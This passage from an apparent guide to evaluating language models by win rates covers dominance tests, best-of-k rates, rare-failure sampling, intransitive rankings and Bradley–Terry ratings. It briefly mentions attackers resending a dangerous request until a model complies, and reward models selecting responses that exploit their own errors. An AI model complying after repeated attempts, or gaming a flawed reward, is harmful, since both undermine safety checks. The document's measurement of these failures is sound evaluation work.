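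If A's scores stochastically dominate B's and the responses are independent, A wins at least half the time, counting ties as half. *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) lists independence among the conditions that guarantee this result and points out that the result does not hold in general. Suppose A scores 1, 2 or 4 and B scores 1, 2 or 3, each equally often. A dominates B, but if the two models share random numbers so that A's 1 always meets B's 2, A's 2 meets B's 3 and A's 4 meets B's 1, B wins two thirds of the time.

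A win rate above 50% does not show first-order dominance. *A contamination model* illustrates this with scores that follow bell curves. The model with the higher mean always has a win rate above 50%, but it has first-order dominance only if both curves are equally wide. Suppose A's scores have a mean of 7.1 and a standard deviation of 2, and B's have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A wins about 52% of comparisons, but it scores below 4 about 6% of the time, which B practically never does. *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) concludes that winning more than half the time is too loose a condition to describe dominance, though the exact win probability is still informative.

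The link between dominance and the win rate also holds only within a single prompt. In the earlier example, each model got every score from 1 to 9 once across the three prompts, yet A won 56% of the cross-pairs on every prompt. If B's 9 had been a 10, B would have dominated A over the pooled scores and still lost on all three prompts.

### Dominance tests for language models

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, used dominance to rank models by their risk of bad output. Real models seldom dominate each other at every score, so they measured how far each pair was from dominance. For first-order dominance of A over B, the measure is:

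violation ratio = ∫ (Q_B − Q_A)₊² / ∫ (Q_B − Q_A)²

Q is a model's score at a given percentile, and the integrals run over all percentiles. The plus sign means that the numerator includes only percentiles where B is ahead. The ratio is 0 if A dominates and 1 if B does. If A scores 8, 8, 8 and 0 and B always scores 7, the ratio is 49/(49 + 3), or about 0.94, because squaring gives A's one large loss far more weight than its three narrow wins. The second-order version replaces the scores with running totals from the worst response upward.

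Nitsure and colleagues tested 12 models on 5,000 instructions and combined eight automatic quality measures into one score for each response. Google's Flan-T5 placed near last in the dominance rankings but sixth by mean win rate, the measure used by leaderboards such as HELM. The researchers attribute the difference to the win rate's failure to account for how bad a model's worst responses are.

They also compared the rankings with one based on ChatGPT's scores, and the ranking from second-order dominance agreed with it better than the win-rate ranking did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they also used second-order dominance to turn ChatGPT's scores into a ranking. The Flan-T5 result is more convincing because it shows directly that the choice of summary can move a model several places in the ranking.

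A second test measured toxic language. Five models each wrote ten completions for each of about 20,000 prompts, half of them toxic. MosaicML's MPT-30B ranked as the least toxic and Llama 2 70B as the most, and the larger Llama 2 models were more toxic than the smaller ones. First-order and second-order dominance mostly ranked the models the same way, so second-order dominance's extra weight on the worst responses made little difference.

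*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) extends these tests to compare models on several measures at once. On the same instruction data, its ranking was closer to GPT's scores than rankings made by first combining the measures into one number.

*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) compares five decoding methods and human writing on 50 prompts, using measures with different scales. It treats differences in an automatic score as meaningful but uses two sets of human ratings only as an order. One method dominates another if its expected quality is at least as high under every way of valuing the results that is consistent with these scales. This often leaves two methods unranked, which is fair when one has better human ratings and the other a better automatic score.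 The paper reports that human writing was at least as good as the machine text, although the raters were two of the researchers, who did not know the source of each text.

In *Betting on Bets*, Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026) developed dominance tests that stay valid when someone checks the results after every observation. They apply the tests to baseball but recommend them for any outcomes that have similar means or can only be ranked, as in many comparisons of language models.

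Dominance has also become a training target. A common way to train a safer model is to limit the average harm of its responses, which can allow rare but severe harm. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to have lower harm scores than a reference model across the whole distribution, with adjustable weight on the worst cases. Its responses were about as helpful as those of a model trained to limit average harm, and they were less harmful, including on a separate safety test.

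### Best and worst of several responses

Some uses of a model depend on the best or worst of several responses rather than on a single random one. A writing tool may generate four drafts and show only the best, or an attacker may resend a dangerous request until the model complies. The evaluator can estimate win rates for these cases from the N responses already collected. The best-of-k win rate compares the best of k responses from A with the best of k from B, averaged over every possible choice of k responses from each model's N. The worst-of-k win rate does the same with the worst responses.

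In the running example, any two of A's responses include at least one 8, so A always wins at best-of-2. There are six ways to choose two of A's four responses, and three of them include the 0, so A wins half the time at worst-of-2. Three of the four ways to choose three responses include the 0, so A wins a quarter of the time at worst-of-3.

| k | A's best-of-k win rate | A's worst-of-k win rate |
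|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

The table shows differences that the 75% win rate doesn't capture. A is better for someone who can discard bad drafts, while B is better for someone who has to rely on every response.

There is no need to list all the choices. After sorting a model's scores from lowest to highest, the chance that the i-th is the best or the worst of k randomly chosen responses is:

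best: C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)

worst: C(N − i, k − 1) / C(N, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For each cross-pair, the evaluator multiplies the result by the chances for its two responses, then adds up the products.

These estimates are correct on average but can be very noisy. If A's true rate of bad responses is 25%, two fresh responses will both be bad about 6% of the time, so its true best-of-2 win rate is about 94%, not 100%. When k equals N, there is only one way to choose k responses from each model, so each prompt gives a single comparison. N should therefore be several times larger than k.

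The calculation also assumes that whatever picks the best response agrees with the judge. If a product uses its own reward model to choose among drafts, the evaluator should use that model to pick the responses and a separate judge to compare them. Otherwise the result will look too good. Sriraman and Block warn that, as the number of drafts grows, a flawed reward model increasingly picks responses that score well because of its errors.

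### How much choosing the best can add

A model can get a high win rate against itself just by having more attempts. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best of n responses beats one fresh response from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, counting a tie as half a win. All n + 1 responses come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best, and n of them belong to the side with more attempts. The limit is 80% for best-of-4 and 90% for best-of-9.

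Ties lower the win rate of the best of several responses against a single response. If a model gives right and wrong answers equally often, the best of two has a win rate of 62.5% instead of 66.7%, and more attempts can't raise this above 75%, because the single response is also right half the time. But if every distinct response has its own score and none has more than a 0.1% chance of appearing, best-of-4 falls short of 80% by at most 0.15 percentage points.

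An evaluator who compares the best of four responses from A with a single response from B could therefore report a win rate of 80% for two identical models. Both models need the same number of attempts, unless the evaluator wants to test the difference in attempts too. The bound also shows how little a win rate depends on margins. Even if all of a model's responses scored between 7.00 and 7.01, the best of nine would still beat a single response 90% of the time.

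### Training for one win rate and using another

Balashankar and colleagues studied what happens when developers train a model for the ordinary win rate but users get the best of several responses. Training usually limits how far a model can move from its starting point, so improving one part of its distribution of responses leaves less room to improve another. In calculations on a simplified language model, training rewards that were optimal or nearly optimal for the ordinary win rate were suboptimal for both best-of-4 and worst-of-4.

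Their solution changes the reward in two steps. First, they sample 100 responses per prompt from the starting model and replace each response's raw reward with u, the share of those 100 that it beats. Second, they choose a reward based on u to suit the type of win rate. For the ordinary win rate, they use u unchanged. For best-of-4, they use e¹⁰ᵘ. Beating another 10 of the 100 responses multiplies this reward by about 2.7, so the largest gains are at the top. For worst-of-4, they use −e⁻¹⁰ᵘ, which mostly penalises responses near the bottom.

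The tests used Google's PaLM 2 models. Compared with the best existing training methods, the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher on helpful dialogue and up to 8% higher on summaries, and the worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness was up to 5% higher. The exact gains are uncertain because the judge, a larger PaLM 2 model, agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time. But the result is a practical reason to compute more than one win rate, since a new version of a model may give better single responses than the old one and still be no better for a product that shows the best of four.

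### Failures too rare to appear

If a model fails on a prompt with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent responses is (1 − p)ᴺ. With eight responses, an evaluator misses a 1-in-100 failure about 92% of the time:

| Failure rate | Chance of missing it in 8 responses | In 50 | In 150 | Responses needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 43% | 0.5% | Almost 0% | 29 |
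| 1 in 100 | 92% | 61% | 22% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 95% | 86% | 2,995 |

Rare failures barely change a win rate, even with unlimited sampling. Suppose model A is identical to model B except that one in 100 of its responses is a disaster that always loses. A's win rate against B is 49.5%, and it would be the same if those responses were only slightly worse than all of B's.

Using many prompts makes it easier to estimate how often a model fails, but not to identify which prompts it fails on. If A fails 1% of the time on each of 100 prompts, 800 responses will almost certainly include a failure, yet most of the prompts will appear safe. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured this on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. When they increased the number of responses per prompt from five to 150, the share of Qwen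 2.5 7B's responses that were unsafe barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the unsafe share stayed at 0.63% while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290.

Some of these extra failures may be the judge's mistakes. The automatic judge agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200 responses. Even a judge that wrongly flags only one safe response in 200 has about a 53% chance of flagging at least one of 150 safe responses to a prompt. People should check the flagged responses before counting the prompts as unsafe.

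Broadwater and Broadwater also tried to predict which prompts with no failures in the first five responses would fail later. They trained a program on the wording and meaning of the prompts and on the early results. Testing only the 10% of prompts the program ranked riskiest found 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. Choosing the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well.

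Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled much further. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training, and compared one greedy response per request with 10,000 sampled ones:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
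|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking depends on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more after about 1,000. Longjohn and colleagues' 50 samples per prompt revealed failures that a greedy test had missed, but would not have been enough to show this reversal.

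Drawing 10,000 responses per request is too expensive for most evaluators, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change:

estimated risk = average of [ h(x) × p(x) / q(x) ]

Here h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is its probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model produces harmful responses 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model are then harmful, and each counts as 0.001, so the original model's estimated risk is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

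*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and repeatedly moves the sampling budget to unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the failure. Both methods read or change the model's internal activity, so an outside evaluator cannot use them on a commercial model that returns only text.

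A precise failure rate for one wording of a prompt may still be a poor guide to real use. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to mislead the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator looking for rare failures therefore needs to vary the wording as well as sample repeated responses.

### Variety among a model's answers

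Suppose someone looking for a company name asks each model for an idea ten times. A gives the same good name every time, while B gives ten different names that are each just as good. Every comparison between a name from A and a name from B is a tie, so the win rate is 50%, although B is far more useful. More responses or a better judge would not change this, because the judge never sees two responses from the same model together.

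A win rate is based on comparisons of single responses, so it can't measure how varied a model's responses are, as in the earlier Scattergories example. Zhang and Ranganath's formula also implies that a model can maximise its win rate against a fixed opponent by always giving the one response that wins most often, so training for win rate alone can reward a loss of variety.

Best-of-k win rates don't solve the problem, because they measure variation in quality, not in content. If a model suggests ten different names that all score 8, its best score is 8, the same as if it had suggested one of those names ten times. Automatic scores for lexical diversity, such as the one Garces Arias and colleagues include in their quality measure, don't solve it either, because a model can write the same text every time even if that text uses varied words.

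To measure variety, the evaluator has to look at several responses from one model together. For short answers, it may be enough to count the distinct valid ones, which gives one name for A and ten for B. For longer work, a judge can read five responses from each model and decide which set is more useful to someone who wants options. This gives a win rate for sets of five, which the evaluator should report separately from the win rate for single responses.

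## Ranking three or more models

When only two models are compared, the one that wins more than half of the cross-pairs ranks higher. The pairwise win rates among three or more models may not be consistent with any single ranking, and different ways of combining them can produce different rankings.

### Circles with a consistent scorer

Suppose three models each have three equally likely responses to a prompt, and a pointwise judge scores them as follows:

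| Model | Scores | Mean score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 5 of 9 against B |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 of 9 against C |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 5 of 9 against A |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 56% of the time. The judge has made no mistake, and sampling more responses would not remove the cycle, because these win rates describe the models' full distributions. The cycle does not require equal means either. If A's 9 were a 10, A would have the highest mean and would still lose to C.

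Dice can have the same property. In the 1960s the statistician Bradley Efron designed a set of four dice in which each die beats the next, and the fourth beats the first, with probability two thirds.

Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes (2026), in *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out*, study such circles in clinical trials. They list several conditions that make a circle impossible for three independent sets of outcomes without ties, including these:

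- Every outcome is simply a success or a failure.
- Every distribution is symmetric, as a bell curve is. The widths can differ.
- The distributions all have the same shape and differ only by a shift up or down.

High win rates can also rule out a circle. If A's win rate against B multiplied by B's win rate against C is at least 0.5, A wins at least half of its comparisons with C. Win rates of 75% and 70% meet this condition, with a product of 0.525, but two win rates of 60% don't, since their product is only 0.36.

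The rule is useful in medicine because doctors often can't ethically compare a new treatment with no treatment. In one of the paper's cases, replacing a heart valve through a catheter beat open surgery with a win ratio of 1.88, and surgery beat non-surgical care with an estimated win ratio of 11.11. These correspond to win rates of about 65% and 92%, whose product is 0.60, so the catheter procedure should also beat non-surgical care. For two blood thinners, the win rates were about 60% for dabigatran against warfarin and 72% for warfarin against the older standard of care. Their product is only 0.43, so we can't use the rule to tell how dabigatran compares with the older care.

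Three models can form a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even if one of the win rates is 99%. At least one of the other two would then have to be 61.8% or lower.

These limits apply to independent responses to a single prompt, and they can fail for win rates averaged over prompts. Suppose each model always gives the same response, and the judge ranks the three models differently on different prompts:

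| Number of prompts | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | A | B | C |
| 28 | B | C | A |
| 28 | C | A | B |

A beats B on 72 of the 100 prompts and B beats C on 72, and the product of these two win rates is 0.52. Yet C beats A on 56 prompts. Averaging over the prompts produces a cycle even though no single prompt has one.

For any three responses, a consistent scorer can produce at most two of the results "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". Over any set of prompts, the win rates of A against B, B against C and C against A therefore add up to at most 200%. If the first two add up to at least 150%, C cannot win more than half of its comparisons with A.

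An evaluator with a pointwise judge has little reason to rely on such rules, because the scores already give A's win rate against C. If a circle appears and is too large to be noise, the evaluator should report it, since no ranking can represent it. Similarly, Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes consider a circle in trials a sign that no treatment is clearly best. Other statisticians treat it as a flaw in the win ratio and prefer summaries such as means and medians, which cannot form a circle because each describes one group on its own. For language models, a mean is a good alternative only if the steps on the judge's scale have a real meaning.

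### Circles in a judge's verdicts

A pairwise judge can also prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. This cycle involves only three fixed responses, so it comes from the judge, not from variation in the models' responses.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using AlpacaEval's prompts and one stored response per model. The judge saw every pair in both orders. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on three responses were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed widely in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% in every case, which is close to the 25% expected from choosing at random. On more than 96% of prompts, at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three preferences changed when the responses swapped places.

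GPT-4 Turbo still produced some circles on prompts where the order of the responses made no difference to any of its preferences, so position bias was not the only cause. Adding a checklist to the judge's instructions slightly reduced the number of circles. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased circles, and allowing ties increased both.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues found at least one inconsistency in 11.7% of sets of four responses and 24.3% of sets of five, with GPT-4o as judge. The rates rise with set size partly because a set of four contains four groups of three and a set of five contains ten. Most of the inconsistencies involved ties. For example, a judge might call the first and second responses equal, and the second and third equal, but prefer the first to the third. That can be reasonable if the judge ignores small differences, as with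 the two-point threshold described earlier. Adding up the judge's probabilities from both orders, which turns many ties into wins, reduced the rates to 2.8% and 6.0%.

Circular verdicts on individual prompts seem to have little effect on which model wins overall. When Xu and colleagues compared 20 models using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they found no circles in the average win rates. The sizes of the win rates were still not perfectly consistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% against the other, but GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4 Turbo won 72%.

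### Shared random numbers with three models

Sharing random numbers between models can also change a ranking. In the method that Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested, the sampler adds a random number to the log of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. With sharing, every model adds the same random numbers.

For a prompt with one better and one worse response, suppose A gives the better one with probability p and B with a smaller probability r. The chances of a win are:

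| | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | p(1 − r) | r(1 − p) |
| Shared random numbers | p − r | 0 |

A's lead, its wins minus its losses, is p − r in both cases. Sharing therefore never changes which of two models is ahead on such a prompt, but it can change the order of three. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two equally weighted prompts. Each model's average win rate against the other two, with no credit for ties, is:

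| Model | Chance of the better response, prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average accuracy | Win rate, independent draws | Win rate, shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 70.0% | 15.45% | 5.25% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 69.0% | 15.68% | 2.25% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.23% | 3.00% |

With independent draws, C comes first and A last, although A is the most accurate. With shared random numbers, the ranking is A, C, B, which matches their order of accuracy. Corvelo Benz and colleagues therefore argue that the randomness of ordinary sampling can make a model look better than it is.

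But the reversal comes from giving no credit for ties. With half credit, the win rate for right-or-wrong responses is 50% plus half the difference in accuracy:

| Comparison | Half-credit win rate |
|---|---|
| A against B | 50% + (70 − 69)/2 = 50.5% |
| A against C | 50% + (70 − 69.5)/2 = 50.25% |
| C against B | 50% + (69.5 − 69)/2 = 50.25% |

The averages are 50.375% for A, 50% for C and 49.625% for B, whether or not the models share random numbers. A ranks last by strict win rate because it ties most often. With independent draws, about 69.9% of A's comparisons are ties, compared with 67.9% of B's and 67.6% of C's. This small difference outweighs A's even smaller lead in accuracy.

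The effect was milder in their experiment with six Llama models, 500 questions and ten seeds. Three of the models had about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the others were compressed versions of the largest. These are the average win rates against the other five models, again with no credit for ties:

| Model | Independent draws | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 38.63% | 36.70% |
| 8B, compressed to 8 bits | 38.25% | 35.62% |
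| 8B, compressed to 4 bits | 34.63% | 33.39% |
| 8B, compressed to 4 bits with another method (AWQ) | 33.10% | 31.64% |
| 3B | 28.28% | 27.87% |
| 1B | 16.64% | 16.50% |

Sharing random numbers did not reverse the order of any two models. It widened the gap between the full 8B model and its 8-bit version from 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points, so they no longer ranked joint first. The gap probably widened partly because similar models tied more often. Ties between these two models rose by 24%.

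The error bars, about 0.2 points either way, are too narrow to include between-prompt noise. With 500 prompts, error bars that included it would be this narrow only if the win rates on individual prompts had a standard deviation of about two points. The 8-bit model's second place is therefore less certain on other questions than the separate ranks suggest. The method also requires models that share a token vocabulary and access to their token probabilities, which rules out many comparisons between models from different developers.

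Half credit removes the effect of sharing only when responses are right or wrong. With graded scores, how the evaluator pairs the responses can matter even without any ties. Suppose three seeds are equally likely and produce these scores:

| Seed | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | B |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | B |

A wins one comparison in three if both models always use the same seed, but 5 of 9 cross-pairs if they draw independently, as in the circle above. Sharing seeds reverses the winner here, though the mean scores stay equal. As with two models, a ranking meant for users should use independent draws.

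### Ranking against one baseline

The number of verdicts needed to compare every pair of models grows quickly as models are added. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so with eight responses per model, a pairwise judge would need 12,160 verdicts per prompt to compare each response with every response from the other models. Comparing one baseline model with the other 19 takes 1,216 verdicts. A pointwise judge needs only 160 scores, one per response, to cover all 190 pairs.

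A single baseline can determine the ranking. In the circle of A, B and C, the baseline has a win rate of 50% against itself, so the results are:

| Baseline | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A | B |
| B | A | B | C |
| C | B | C | A |

Each baseline puts a different model first. Real models rarely form such a cycle, but their rankings still change with the baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. They attribute this to inconsistent verdicts, although noise would also make closely matched models change places. Comparing every pair of models brought the ranking closer to Arena's. With length control, about 13 of the 190 pairs were ordered differently from Arena's ranking, compared with about 17 in AlpacaEval's.

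They also tested a tournament that adds one new model at a time and needs fewer matches. After each match, the method updates the new model's rating and picks an opponent with a similar rating. A model joining a leaderboard of 20 needs to play about five opponents instead of all of them. The resulting rankings were almost as close to Arena's as those from comparing every pair.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested the choice of baseline on a larger scale. They compared 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version, using five open-weight judges. They ranked the models against each possible baseline, then checked how well each ranking agreed with the one from all 231 pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, three of the baselines gave these results:

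| Baseline | Strength | Agreement (Kendall's τ) | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Middle | 0.957 | About 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Weak | 0.827 | About 20 |
| o3 | Strongest | 0.818 | About 21 |

The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines because their results were too one-sided. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts couldn't distinguish the other models. With o3 as the baseline, a typical pair of models received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the best baseline by this measure.

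The lost prompts greatly increase the sample size needed. Suppose one of two models does better on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ. By the study's calculation, an evaluator needs 617 such prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the baseline and about 1,370 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard contains.

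The choice of baseline also affected how well the rankings agreed with human votes. Depending on the judge, τ with Arena's ranking was 0.18 to 0.31 higher for the best baseline than for the worst. Even when the judges compared all the pairs, none agreed with people very closely. Their τ ranged from 0.33 for the worst judge to 0.51 for the best, a difference of about 0.18.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a single baseline mainly when there is a natural choice, such as the newly trained model when researchers compare a new training method with a similar existing one. With three or fewer models, comparing every pair takes no more work than comparing each model with an outside baseline. For larger leaderboards, they recommend a baseline from the middle of the group. In their tests, a trial with ten prompts was usually enough to identify the least informative baselines.

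The study used one response per model per prompt. Sampling more responses could recover some of the lost information, because two models that both lose a single comparison with o3 might win 2% and 15% of their cross-pairs. But a very strong baseline would still make such differences small and hard to measure.

### Average win rates and Bradley–Terry ratings

A simple alternative is to average each model's win rates against all the others. In the circle, this gives every model 50%, which is a fair summary of a three-way tie. But the average depends on which opponents are in the group. If a developer adds an exact copy of B, which A tends to beat and C tends to lose to, A's average rises to 51.9% and C's falls to 48.1%, although neither model has changed.

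Averages are also misleading when models have faced different opponents. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with C, B wins 70% with D, and C wins 75% with D. B has a higher average than A, but it faced a weaker opponent. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for this by giving each model a score x:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)))

A computer finds the scores that make the observed results most likely. Under this model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. A's odds against C are 1.5 and C's odds against D are 3, so A's odds against D are 4.5. B's odds against D are about 2.33, so A's odds against B are 4.5/2.33, or about 1.93, and A should beat B about 66% of the time.

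Leaderboards often convert these scores to the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in the leader's favor, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning.

If every pair of models has the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks the models in the same order as their average win rates. Unlike those averages, it can also handle missing or uneven matches. But it cannot represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It would give all three models equal scores and predict a 50% win rate for each pair, instead of the actual 56%.

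The basic model has no ties. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe the usual solutions. One is to count a tie as half a win for each model before fitting the scores. Two older methods instead predict how often ties occur, using an extra parameter ν. With π = exp(x), the chances that model i wins are:

Rao–Kupper: πᵢ / (πᵢ + νπⱼ)

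Davidson: πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

Swapping i and j gives the chance that model j wins, and the remainder is the chance of a tie. In the Rao–Kupper model, a tie means that the difference in quality was too small for the judge to notice. The Davidson model keeps the odds between a win and a loss the same as in Bradley–Terry. Both predict fewer ties as the gap between models grows. If equal models tie 20% of the time, ν is 1.5 for Rao–Kupper and 0.5 for Davidson, and the predictions are:

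| | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal models, either method | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Scores that imply odds of 3 to 1, Rao–Kupper | 66.7% | 15.2% | 18.2% |
| Scores that imply odds of 3 to 1, Davidson | 61.7% | 17.8% | 20.6% |

One value of ν for all pairs does not fit Arena's votes well. On data from 129 models, both methods had errors of more than 10% for ties. Ameli and colleagues computed a separate tie parameter for each pair from values for its two models, which reduced the error by a factor of about 100. The choice of statistical model hardly affected the top of the ranking but moved some of the lower-ranked models.

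An evaluator can fit ratings to cross-pairs by entering each prompt's win rate as a fraction of a win. If A wins 45 of 64 cross-pairs on a prompt, A gets 0.70 of a win and B gets 0.30. Entering all 64 as separate votes would make the ratings look far too precise. To get error bars, the evaluator should again resample whole prompts, keeping every model's responses to each one, and refit the ratings each time.

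### When models resemble one another

Bradley–Terry assumes that the same scores predict the result of every match. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for related models. Based on the two models' results against the same opponents, Llama 3 70B should have beaten Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of the votes with a winner. It won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes.

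They measured the effect by adding a multiplier, k, for each kind of relationship:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (xᵢ − xⱼ)

For unrelated models, k is 1. A value above 1 means that the stronger of two related models wins more often than its score predicts. With k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%. The estimates depend on how the researchers counted ties:

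| Treatment of ties | Versions of the same model | Sizes within a generation | Other models from the same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Davidson model | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Half credit gives the smallest values, probably because related models tie more often. Ties made up 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 35% of votes between unrelated models. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern less clearly, with multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 when ties were dropped.

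One possible explanation is that people judge similar responses on the few details that differ, so a small improvement stands out. Pairs of models with more similar wording did tend to have more decisive results. The effect could also arise from averaging over prompts, even if Bradley–Terry were exactly right on each one. Suppose a new version of a model beats the old version 65% of the time on every prompt. The old version wins 5% of comparisons against an unrelated model on half the prompts and 95% on the other half, for an average of 50%. The new version would then win about 9% and 97%, for an average of 53%. Someone who applied Bradley–Terry to these averages would expect the new version to beat the old one 53% of the time instead of 65%.

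Bakshi and colleagues tried to account for differences between prompts by sorting them into 20 topics and scoring each model separately on each topic. The multipliers stayed above 1, but broad topics can't capture all the differences between individual prompts. Sampling many responses to each prompt would be a better test, because the evaluator could check the Bradley–Terry model on each prompt separately.

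The problem affects predicted win rates much more than the ranking. About 89% of Arena's votes are between unrelated models. Correcting for the relationships between models changed ratings by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most, and no two related models changed places. The researchers also tested a more flexible correction, Ameli and colleagues' method of estimating how models' results vary together, but it hardly improved predictions of held-out votes.

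Similar models can also distort a choice among three responses. In a separate experiment, four language-model judges picked the best of three responses to 200 prompts. Suppose one response comes from model A and another from an unrelated model, T. The odds of choosing T over A were about 10% higher when the third response came from a close relative of A than when it came from another unrelated model, because judges who picked the relative did so mostly in place of A. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the increase was only about 3% and its error bar included zero, so part of the overall effect may come from related models doing well on the same prompts. Evaluators should still not treat a choice among two close relatives and a third model as a fair contest.

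A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should compare the two directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate between two related models to within about three percentage points. Ratings based only on votes against other models stayed about 2.5 points off, no matter how many votes were used.
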